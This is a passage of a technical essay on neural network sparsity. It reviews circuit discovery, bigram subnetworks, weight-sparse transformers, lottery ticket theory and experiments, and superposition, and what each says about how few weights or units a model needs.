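completeness = (model without circuit − everything removed) / (full model − everything removed)

Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.8, the model without the circuit 0.6, and the model with everything removed 0.5. Faithfulness is then 0.94 and completeness 0.03. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If both were near 1, the circuit would be sufficient but not necessary.

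### Predicting a token from the one before it

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the part of a language model that makes the simplest useful predictions. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so after "New" it gives "York" a high probability whatever came before. They learned masks for Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters, training each subnetwork to match bigram probabilities with every other weight the mask covers set to zero.

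They measured how closely each subnetwork matched the bigram model by calculating the correlation r between the two models' surprisals. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token. The table shows the subnetworks they analysed most closely, which were the sparsest ones that still matched bigram predictions well.

| Model | Weights kept | Share of the weights in its layers | Correlation with bigram surprisals |
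|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 904,866 | 1.07% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 727,556 | 0.10% | 0.946 |
| Pythia 160M | 7,238,986 | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 1,378,087 | 0.17% | 0.959 |

The full Pythia 1B model has a correlation of only 0.632, since it also uses the earlier text. In every model, the correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights. The number of weights needed for bigram prediction therefore hardly depends on model size, so these weights make up a smaller share of larger models.

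These shares exclude the tables that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions, which the mask always keeps. In Pythia 1B the tables hold about 200 million weights, so the working subnetwork is about a fifth of the model when they are counted. Much of the subnetwork's performance also comes from the tables, which gave a correlation of 0.628 on their own and 0.936 with a single learned linear map between them.

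The first feed-forward block holds more of the subnetwork than any other block. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights are in feed-forward blocks and 17.9% are in attention. Only 6.3% are in the query and key matrices, which makes sense because bigram prediction doesn't use earlier tokens.

A token's vector also shifts most sharply in the first layer from representing the current token to representing the next one. Chang and Bergen fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to the model's final vectors and measured how far the map had to rotate them. In Pythia 160M's bigram subnetwork, the first layer reduced the median rotation from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each matrix had a much weaker effect.

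Removing the bigram subnetwork severely damaged the full model's predictions, and the model then wrote text that repeated one common token. Removing a random subnetwork of equal size, spread over the matrices in the same way, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained sparse "optimal" subnetworks to reproduce the full model's predictions. Removing one of these did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, although in Pythia 1B the optimal subnetwork was over five times larger. That optimal subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, 15.3 times as many as expected by chance.

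Chang and Bergen conclude that the subnetwork is both necessary and sufficient for basic predictions. But their tests show that it is sufficient for bigram prediction and necessary for language modelling in general, which are different functions. Removing it also changes the input to every later layer, and the removed weights could include a few super weights, which a random selection would almost certainly miss. The damage caused by removing the subnetwork therefore doesn't show on its own that the model relies on bigram statistics.

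Finding a subnetwork with a mask also doesn't prove that the model learned the subnetwork's function. Chang and Bergen gave Pythia 1B random weights everywhere except in the trained token tables, and still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986. This shows that choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. It doesn't show that 0.17% of random weights would be enough, because the search had no sparsity penalty, and such searches usually keep about half the weights. The removal test helps check whether the model used the subnetwork, because deleting weights it did not use would do little harm.

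### Training models with most weights at zero

Ordinary training does nothing to confine a task to a few weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI encouraged this in small transformers trained on Python code by limiting the number of nonzero weights. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They also kept only about one in four activations.

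They then tested 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes, which include neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed nodes outside the mask at their average values over the training data. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights connecting its nodes. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

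Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with comparable loss on the training text. The difference in the number of units may be smaller, because the same units can have fewer edges between them in a sparse network. For example, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense network but might have only 20 in a sparse one.

The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first feed-forward block responds to either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening quote and the second's as a value to copy its type. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuits from otherwise intact models, the models performed much worse on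 the tasks.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. As with pruning, scattered zeros save little time, because an H100 graphics chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion otherwise. The researchers also struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models to match the abilities of leading dense ones.

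The researchers also gave these models a full table of bigram scores, with one entry for each pair of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, so that the sparse weights would not have to memorise common pairs. The circuit sizes do not include this table, which has about 4.2 million entries.

Gao and colleagues studied an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the two models' internal states. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the dense model, which then gave a much higher probability to a single quotation mark. This suggests that both models represent the type of quotation mark, but the dense model may spread that information over many units.

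### Circuits among ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues found small circuits in dense models without retraining them. They selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four grammatical patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 feed-forward neurons, or about 0.04% of the model's 458,752, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers count a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

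But the circuit consists only of feed-forward neurons, and the test apparently leaves all the attention heads in place. The test therefore shows that 200 neurons can do the feed-forward part of the task with attention intact.

Earlier studies found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they counted the outputs of the down projection, whereas Arora and colleagues count its inputs. Counting inputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the gate acts on each input separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to develop distinct roles, while the down projection mixes the inputs together.

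A better attribution method, RelP, reduced the size further. For each text, it treats attention weights, rescaling factors and the effect of SiLU as constants, which makes the estimates simpler and more reliable. When a neuron multiplies a by b, the usual calculation counts the product twice by crediting a × b to each factor, so RelP halves each credit.

On the agreement task, circuits of individual neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, even though the autoencoders' dictionaries had eight times as many features as the layer had channels. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many researchers train them because they had expected individual neurons to be poor building blocks due to superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many units. Using neurons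 also avoids the error that autoencoders introduce by reproducing the activations only approximately.

Gao and colleagues describe other, earlier circuits of learned features that were much larger, with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Those circuits come from different experiments with different thresholds, so their size is not evidence that features are worse than neurons. Whether a circuit is small also depends on what researchers count. Arora and colleagues' circuits, for example, have few neurons but many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

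They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons whose estimated effect was above a cutoff, and sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the neurons in a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

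This is strong evidence that a few neurons can control an answer, but it is not evidence that 257 neurons are enough to produce it, because the researchers did not report removing all the others. A lower cutoff would also have counted more neurons.

### What a successful test can miss

A circuit can pass these tests without being able to do the task in ordinary use. The agreement score compares only two words. If a circuit gave "are" a probability of 2%, "is" 0.1%, and nonsense the remaining 97.9%, the difference in logits would be 3.0, which would count as a clear success. The bigram test is more demanding in this respect because it covers whatever token comes next. Gao and colleagues rescaled and shifted the final logits before measuring the loss because their pruned models often had the wrong level of confidence. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

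As in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, the choice of ablation method affects which parts seem to matter. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to recall whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. A circuit without the part that copies the name can therefore pass under patching, but not under mean ablation. In the researchers' early experiments, patching made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were less satisfactory.

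A circuit may also work only on prompts like those used to find it. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the full model did make these errors on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is good evidence that the circuit describes how the model does the task. But the model uses a shortcut that works on short lists, so passing the original test did not show a general ability to count brackets.

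Different search methods can find different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods on six tasks and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16 on average when the parts were neurons, and by 0.23 when they were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. One method's head-and-block circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed these circuits more than changing the task did.

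This disagreement may come partly from real redundancy and partly from error. When Li and Subramani removed the neurons selected as responsible for choosing the right name in a sentence, accuracy did not change. Either the method had picked the wrong neurons or other neurons took over the task.

Circuit size also depends on the search method. In Gao and colleagues' models, learned masks gave far smaller circuits than attribution did at every target loss. As with pruning, the size of a working circuit is therefore only an upper limit on the size needed for the task.

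### Whether small circuits add up to a small network

A network that performs many tasks could need most of its weights even if the circuit for each task were tiny. For example, a thousand tasks that each use 0.1% of the weights would together use the whole network if their circuits didn't overlap, but only 0.1% of it if they all used the same weights.

| How the circuits overlap | Share of the network that 1,000 tasks use | Number of tasks that fills the network |
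|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 1,000 |
| As much as random selection would produce | 63% | About 4,600 to fill 99% |
| Half of each circuit is a core common to all | 50% | About 2,000 |
| Nine tenths of each circuit is a common core | 10% | About 10,000 |

A core shared across tasks lets the network hold more of them before it is full, but each new task still takes up some additional capacity. A thousand tasks is also a low estimate for a general language model if a task can be as narrow as choosing between single and double quotes in Python.

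The measured overlap between tasks' circuits depends on the size of the parts compared. Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole attention heads and blocks are largely the same for unrelated tasks. With one of their methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any neurons.

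Circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for two science tests from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its score by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results, with no large set of features shared across tasks.

This near-zero overlap cannot last as the number of tasks grows. Li and Subramani selected 10% of neurons for each prompt, and only about 4% of those typically recurred in at least half of a task's prompts. The recurring group must therefore contain between about 0.4% and 0.8% of all neurons, so at most 250 such groups could fit in a model without overlapping. Six tasks are too few to show how the overlap would change as more are added. Two random groups, each containing 0.4% of neurons, would have an overlap of only about 0.002, which is hard to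 distinguish from no overlap.

One weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out. Even in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the four main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but closing quotes uses only nine of them.

Functions also seem to become less compact as training continues. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights could reproduce bigram surprisals with a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 of Pythia 1B's training, but only 0.919 at step 143,000. In Gao and colleagues' models, training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Li and Subramani found that the circuits of OLMo-2-1B were most consistent across prompts within the first 32 billion tokens of training and became less consistent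 afterwards. This may be because models reuse weights for new purposes as they learn more, which makes each function harder to separate from the others.

Adding up circuit sizes also assumes that the circuits still work when combined. Each circuit performed its task in tests where the units outside it were held at zero or at an average value. In a combined network, it would also receive changing signals from the other circuits, and the network would need a way to select the right task for the text. Whole-network pruning tests the combination directly, and LLaMA-2-7B lost most of its measured ability when pruned to a tenth of its weights.

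## What theory says about how few units are enough

A pruning experiment or a circuit search can show that a certain number of weights is enough, but a better search might find fewer. A mathematical proof can also rule out any smaller number, though so far only for simplified networks. One relevant body of theory is about how large a network of random weights must be before it contains a subnetwork that already does a given job. Another, superposition, explains how a network can store more features than it has units.

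### Subnetworks that need no training

In 2018 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork which, trained alone, can match the full network. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with its weights still at their random starting values. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network with l layers and weights of limited size, they proved that a wide enough random network with 2l layers almost certainly contains a subnetwork that closely approximates it.

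Their networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose one connection in the target multiplies its input x by a weight w. Because

w · x = ReLU(w · x) − ReLU(−w · x)

the random network can imitate the connection by sending x through hidden units, some active when x is positive and others when it is negative. Each route through a hidden unit multiplies x by the product of two random weights, which is why the random network needs twice as many layers. Malach and colleagues keep one route of each kind whose product happens to be close to w, and delete the rest.

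If the products were spread evenly between −1 and 1, only one in 100 would fall within 0.01 of a given w. The network would therefore need about 100 routes to have a good chance of containing a match that close, and about 10,000 for a match within 0.0001. The number of routes needed is proportional to 1/e, where e is the error allowed.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this to log(1/e) by keeping several routes and adding them up. Suppose the target weight is 0.41 and the random products are

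0.83, −0.57, 0.29, −0.12, 0.68, −0.91

The single number closest to 0.41 is 0.29, which is off by 0.12. The sum −0.57 + 0.29 + 0.68 = 0.40 is off by only 0.01. The same six numbers work for other targets. For −0.25, the closest single number is −0.12, but 0.68 − 0.91 gives −0.23.

Six numbers have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and 20 numbers have over a million. Each extra number doubles the count of possible sums, so the gaps between neighbouring sums roughly halve. Pensia and colleagues rely on a theorem Lueker proved in 1998. If n is at least a constant times log(1/e), n random numbers between −1 and 1 will almost certainly contain, for every target between −0.5 and 0.5, a subset whose sum is within e of it.

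For a whole target network with ten layers of 1,000 units, allowing an error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the logarithmic factor is log₂(1,000 × 1,000 × 10 / 0.01), or about 30. The theorem gives no value for its constant, but if we ignore the constant, the random network needs 20 layers, with every second layer 30,000 units wide. Malach and colleagues' bound on the width grows with d⁵l²/e², where d is the target's width, l is its number of layers and e is the error. For the same example, that expression equals 10²¹.

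Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable, at least for networks with few layers. Pruning a random network stores information in the choice of which weights to keep, rather than in their values as training does. Each weight is either kept or deleted, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible subnetworks. A target weight known to within e can take about 1/e distinguishable values, so a matrix of d² weights has about (1/e)^(d²) distinguishable settings. N must be at least about d² · log₂(1/e) for every setting to have its own subnetwork. A million target weights at an error of 0.01 would therefore need at least 6.6 million random weights.

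### Attention and rounded weights

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) brings the proofs closer to real language models by extending them to attention. A head's query and key matrices affect the scores it gives to tokens only through their product. A random head already has both matrices, so pruning them can match the target head's product without extra layers. The required size of the queries, keys and values again grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

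Otsuka and colleagues' result for complete transformers applies only to those without normalisation layers. This excludes nearly all current language models, in which normalisation turns massive activations into a fixed vector. The proof therefore provides no evidence about whether a model needs those activations.

The other paper, *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* by Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), deals with rounding. The earlier proofs mostly assume weights of unlimited precision, but a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. When weights can take only certain values, a subset can match the target exactly, as the three numbers above would if the target were 0.40. Kumar and colleagues proved results for both exact and approximate matches. In their theorem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of bits, while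 the previous bound for exact matches fell much more slowly.

### The size of the subnetwork and the cost of finding it

In the ten-layer example, the random network still has about 60 weights for every weight in the target, again ignoring the constant. The subnetwork can also be much larger than the target. Pensia and colleagues tested their method on a trained network with 397,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, they drew about 21 random numbers and used optimisation software to find the best subset. The copy was just as accurate, but it used 3,725,871 numbers, or about nine per target weight. This is presumably the count of numbers selected rather than drawn.

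Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that this is a general problem. Under the logarithmic bound, nearly all the suitable subnetworks keep a constant share of the random weights. A sparser subnetwork requires a larger random network to choose from. To match a number by adding exactly k out of n random numbers, with a fixed chance of success, it is enough that

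n ≥ c · log₂(k/e) / H(k/n)

Here c is a constant and H is the binary entropy, which is 1 when k is half of n and falls towards zero as k/n does. Suppose 100 random numbers are enough when the subset contains 50 of them. If the subset may contain only 10% of the numbers, H is 0.47, so the method needs about 210 numbers and keeps 21. At 1%, H is 0.081, so it needs about 1,240 and keeps 12. (These figures ignore the small change in the logarithm.) Shrinking the subset from 50 numbers to 12 requires about 12 times as many numbers to start with.

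Finding the right subset also takes a lot of computation. The subset-sum problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. With 21 numbers there are only about two million subsets, but Pensia and colleagues had to solve a separate problem for each weight in the target network, which took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. They also had to train the target network first, so the method saved no training.

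Finding the best subnetwork without a known target is hard in the worst case. Malach and colleagues point out that a fast method guaranteed to find the best subnetwork of a random three-layer network would also approximate the best two-layer network for any data. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do that. Ordinary training is also hard in the worst case and still usually works, so the argument doesn't rule out pruning methods that succeed on real data.

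Such methods exist, but they train something other than the weights. In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) froze all the weights at random values and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. They then trained the gates, with a penalty for each one left open. On handwritten digits, a small network reached 96% accuracy with 45% of its weights removed, compared with 96.95% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a version of the Swin-T vision transformer reached 80% with half its weights removed, compared with 87.26% for a fully trained one. A wide convolutional network reached 88% with 90.5% removed.

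These results are good for random weights, but the search has one gate per weight, so it adjusts as many numbers as ordinary training does. Natale and colleagues say that methods of this kind generally take at least as much computation as training. Chang and Bergen used the same kind of training to search for a bigram subnetwork among mostly random weights.

### Removing whole units

All these subnetworks come from deleting individual weights. Malach and colleagues also showed that deleting only whole units from a network with one hidden layer is about as powerful as leaving the hidden units random and training only the output weights. Earlier work had shown that a model trained this way may need exponentially many units, or enormous output weights, to approximate a single ReLU unit. But those proofs relied on a target unit with a large bias (a constant added to its input), so the bias might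 have caused the difficulty.

Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, removed the bias and found that deleting whole units is still much less efficient than deleting individual weights. To match one ReLU unit with d inputs to within an error e by deleting whole units, a random network whose output weights are all 1 must start with a number of hidden units at least proportional to d/e. Deleting individual weights requires only about d · log(d/e) hidden units. With 1,000 inputs and an error of 0.0001, that is 10 million hidden units for deleting whole units and about 23,000 for deleting weights, ignoring constants.

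If all inputs but one stay fixed, the output of a ReLU unit is flat on one side of some point and slopes on the other, so its graph has one bend. The target also has one bend, but every random unit kept after pruning adds another. One of these bends must fall within about e of the target's bend, and the others must cancel out. The probability that a random bend falls that close is proportional to e, so the required number of random units grows with 1/e.

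Deleting individual weights avoids the problem because it can leave a hidden unit with only one input. Without a bias, such a unit always bends at zero, and pairs of these units can add up to an almost straight line. A unit in a later layer then makes the one bend the target needs.

Ferré and colleagues suspect that the true number of units needed grows exponentially with d, but they have not proved it. Their theorem applies only to random units that are never trained. Training can shape a small number of units to work together, so the theorem does not limit how few units are enough in a trained network.

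### Storing more features than there are units

The second theory, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), is that trained networks store features as directions. A feature is a property of the input that a network might use, such as whether a word refers to a particular person, and a direction is a particular combination of values across many units. If the directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, a network can store more features than it has units. However, the features then interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like a weak signal of others.

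They demonstrated this with a small network that compresses a list of features x into fewer units and then tries to recover it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b contains a constant for each output. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and two units, with b at zero. We can space the three directions at equal angles, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the two units' values with that feature's direction, then applies ReLU.

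| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, with unit 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B, with unit 2 set to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A feature that is active alone comes through at full strength. When two are active, each comes through at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, that share is 57%.

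ReLU is essential here. Without it, activating feature A would also produce readings of −0.5 for B and C. Over the three inputs with one active feature, the squared errors would add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. A network without superposition, which gave A and B a unit each and ignored C, would do better, with an error of 1. With ReLU, the negative readings become zero and the three-way arrangement has no error on these inputs.

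Elhage and colleagues saw this change when they trained a network with two units on five features of varying importance. When features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon give small positive false readings, which ReLU alone doesn't remove, but a negative bias b can push them below zero.

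In a large network, a function can be concentrated in a few directions even though each direction is spread over thousands of units. Suppose there are 10,000 units and each feature has a random direction of length one. A typical entry in that direction is about 0.01 in size, and so is the typical cosine between two directions. Switching off one unit lowers every feature's reading by about 0.01², or 0.01%. Removing one feature's direction from the network's state destroys that feature but lowers the other features' readings by about 0.01%.

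### Storing features and computing with them

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a small network could in principle store very many features. Computing with those features takes many more units than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute m new features from existing ones, for example by checking whether two features are both present. They proved that, for a broad class of such problems, a network needs at least on the order of √(m log m) units and m log m weights, and they constructed networks that come close to these limits.

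For a million features, again ignoring constants, this comes to about 4,500 units and 20 million weights, while just storing the features could take as few as 20 units. Superposition thus greatly reduces the number of units needed for computation, but the number of weights still has to grow slightly faster than the number of features. This gives some reason to expect that a capable network could have surprisingly few units, but not that the same is true of its weights.

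### Comparing the theories with ablation and pruning

The proofs about random networks predict little about ablation, because they concern which subnetworks exist rather than how training arranges a network. In the subset-sum construction, deleting one random weight can badly distort one connection. For example, removing a weight of 0.68 from a sum of 0.40 leaves −0.28. But the target network has many connections, so this would be disastrous only if the network already depended on that one.

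The proofs suggest that pruning scattered weights should work better than pruning whole units. Xu and colleagues found a large difference in this direction in Llama-3.1-8B. This only weakly supports the theory, because they pruned a trained model, and whole units contain important weights as well as unimportant ones.

Superposition predicts the effect of ablation more clearly. If features are spread over many units, removing a few should slightly damage many features, and the damage should grow gradually. Random removal usually has this effect, but Qin and colleagues found that removing three particular units made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. If those units carry massive activations, the toy model doesn't cover them, because it assumes that features are rare, and massive activations have nearly the same value on every input. Elhage and colleagues also saw no reason for the residual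 stream to favour individual channels, but massive activations appear in a few fixed ones.

Superposition also suggests that a circuit should need many units even for a simple task, but the evidence is mixed. Arora and colleagues needed only on the order of 100 feed-forward neurons for subject-verb agreement, roughly the number of sparse autoencoder features they needed. This counts against heavy superposition in those neurons, at least for that task, but is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' theory that activation functions such as ReLU encourage features to line up with individual units. In their small networks, some units responded to a single feature and others to several.

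A unit that responds to several things does not prove superposition either. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* describes Cammarata's rival explanation that many apparently unrelated responses come from a unit generalising across related patterns.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found small sets of neurons for arithmetic, including some that detect whether a number falls within a certain range.

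The theory matches the measurements best on the number of weights. If the number of features a network can compute is roughly proportional to its number of weights, deleting 90% of the weights should leave room for only about a tenth of the features. LLaMA-2-7B did lose most of its measured ability at that point, even with retraining between stages. The toy model also drops the least important features first when it lacks room, which fits Jin and colleagues' finding that pruned models lose individual facts before they lose the ability to use the prompt. However, Adler and Shavit's bound gives the smallest number of weights that could compute the features, and a trained network may have many more. Such spare weights would explain why deleting the first 20% or 30% often does little harm.

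## Training a sparse network from the start

If a trained network has more weights than it needs, leaving out the extra weights before training would save the most computation. Pruning cannot reduce the computation used for training, because it starts with a fully trained network. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student at MIT, asked in comments to MIT News, if the network never had to be so big, "why can't you just create one that's the right size at the beginning?"

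Researchers could delete over 90% of the weights in a trained image classifier without losing accuracy. But when they gave the remaining connections new random weights and trained them alone, the resulting network was usually less accurate than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to avoid this loss in small networks.

### The lottery ticket experiment

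Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, typically 20% of those that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to the values saved in step 1.

They then repeat the process from step 2 with the smaller network until it is as sparse as they want. For example, they keep a weight that starts at 0.03 and ends at 0.9, but reset it to 0.03, and they remove one that starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.01. Training therefore affects the result only through the mask, which records which weights to keep. The subnetwork is a winning ticket if, when trained from its saved weights, it becomes at least as accurate as the full network in no more training steps.

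| Network | Task | Weights in the full network | Smallest share that still matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 266,000 | 3.6% |
| Three small convolutional networks | CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.7 to 4.3 million | About 2% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 271,000 | 11.8% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 20 million | 1.5% |

A ticket with 21% of LeNet's weights reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network, and one with 13.5% of the weights was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network.

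As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. LeNet then began to lose accuracy when 21.1% of its weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the tickets. So the result depends on the starting values as well as the pattern of connections. The surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started near their final values.

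The starting values matter less at moderate sparsity. Liu and others (2019) removed up to 80% of VGG-19's weights, gave the remaining weights new random values, and matched the full network. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this and found that the original values gave an advantage only when they pruned further. The evidence for a special small subnetwork therefore comes from the sparsest networks.

The third question about small sets was whether training them alone is enough, and in this experiment it was, even with everything else removed. But a ticket consists of scattered weights, not a few units, and the procedure finds it by training the full network first. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that large networks train well because they contain many possible tickets. If so, the extra weights are useful at the start of training even though the finished network can do without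 them.

### Rewinding to an early checkpoint

The original procedure failed in larger networks unless the researchers changed how they trained. VGG-19, for example, yielded winning tickets only with warmup, which increases the learning rate (the size of the updates) gradually at the start. A lower learning rate alone brought its subnetworks within one percentage point of the full network, but they did not match it. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, examined the failures at very high sparsity:

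| Network and task | Full network | Original starting weights | Same mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.2% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the supposed tickets were 2.4 points worse than the full networks and barely better than the controls. Resetting the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, a change called rewinding, allowed the same kind of mask to produce subnetworks that matched the full ones. ResNet-50 needed weights from 5.5% of the way through training, and VGG-16 needed weights from 1.6%.

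To see what changes in those first steps, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same weights but with the data in different random orders. They then averaged the two networks' weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If the error stays low throughout, both copies have reached the same region of good solutions. In every network except LeNet, the mixtures did little better than guessing when the copies started from random weights, but mixing no longer raised the error when they started from a later checkpoint. At these high sparsities, subnetworks matched the full network only if they passed this test.

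A plausible reason is that the mask comes from one finished network. If the next training run can end in a different solution, it may need weights that the mask removed. The experiment shows that the two properties occur together, but not that one causes the other.

The percentage of weights left can mislead when networks differ in size. Rewound subnetworks matched the full network with as little as 1.2% of the weights in VGG-16 and 13.4% in ResNet-20. But VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights and ResNet-20 has 274,000, so the smallest working subnetwork had about 176,000 weights in VGG-16 and only 37,000 in ResNet-20. The very small percentage in VGG-16 mostly reflects how oversized that network is for the task. Even random masks worked in VGG-16 until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained.

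### What a ticket costs to find

Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves 10.7% after ten rounds and 8.6% after eleven, so a search needs eleven training runs to get below 10%. Each run trains a smaller network than the last. If chips could skip every zero at no cost, the total, measured in training runs of the full dense network, would be

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰ = (1 − 0.8¹¹) / 0.2 ≈ 4.6

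Training the ticket itself, the sparse network left after pruning, would add 0.09 of the compute of a dense training run. If chips cannot skip weights set to zero, each run takes as much compute as a dense one, and the total is twelve dense runs.

The first run already produces a trained dense network, so the search can save compute only if someone reuses the ticket. A search that ends with a share d of the weights uses as much compute as (1 − d) / 0.2 dense runs, and each later use of the ticket saves 1 − d of a dense run. It therefore takes five uses to recover the compute spent on the search, however sparse the ticket is. Frankle and colleagues cite work by Morcos and others (2019) in which rewound subnetworks transferred between image tasks, so reuse is possible in some cases. It does not help a developer who wants to train one large model once.

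Pruning to the target size in a single round greatly reduces the computation needed for the search, to one training run of the dense network. In LeNet, sparse subnetworks ("tickets") found this way were more accurate than the full network with as little as about 5% of its weights. But Frankle and Carbin found that pruning over repeated rounds produced more accurate tickets at small sizes.

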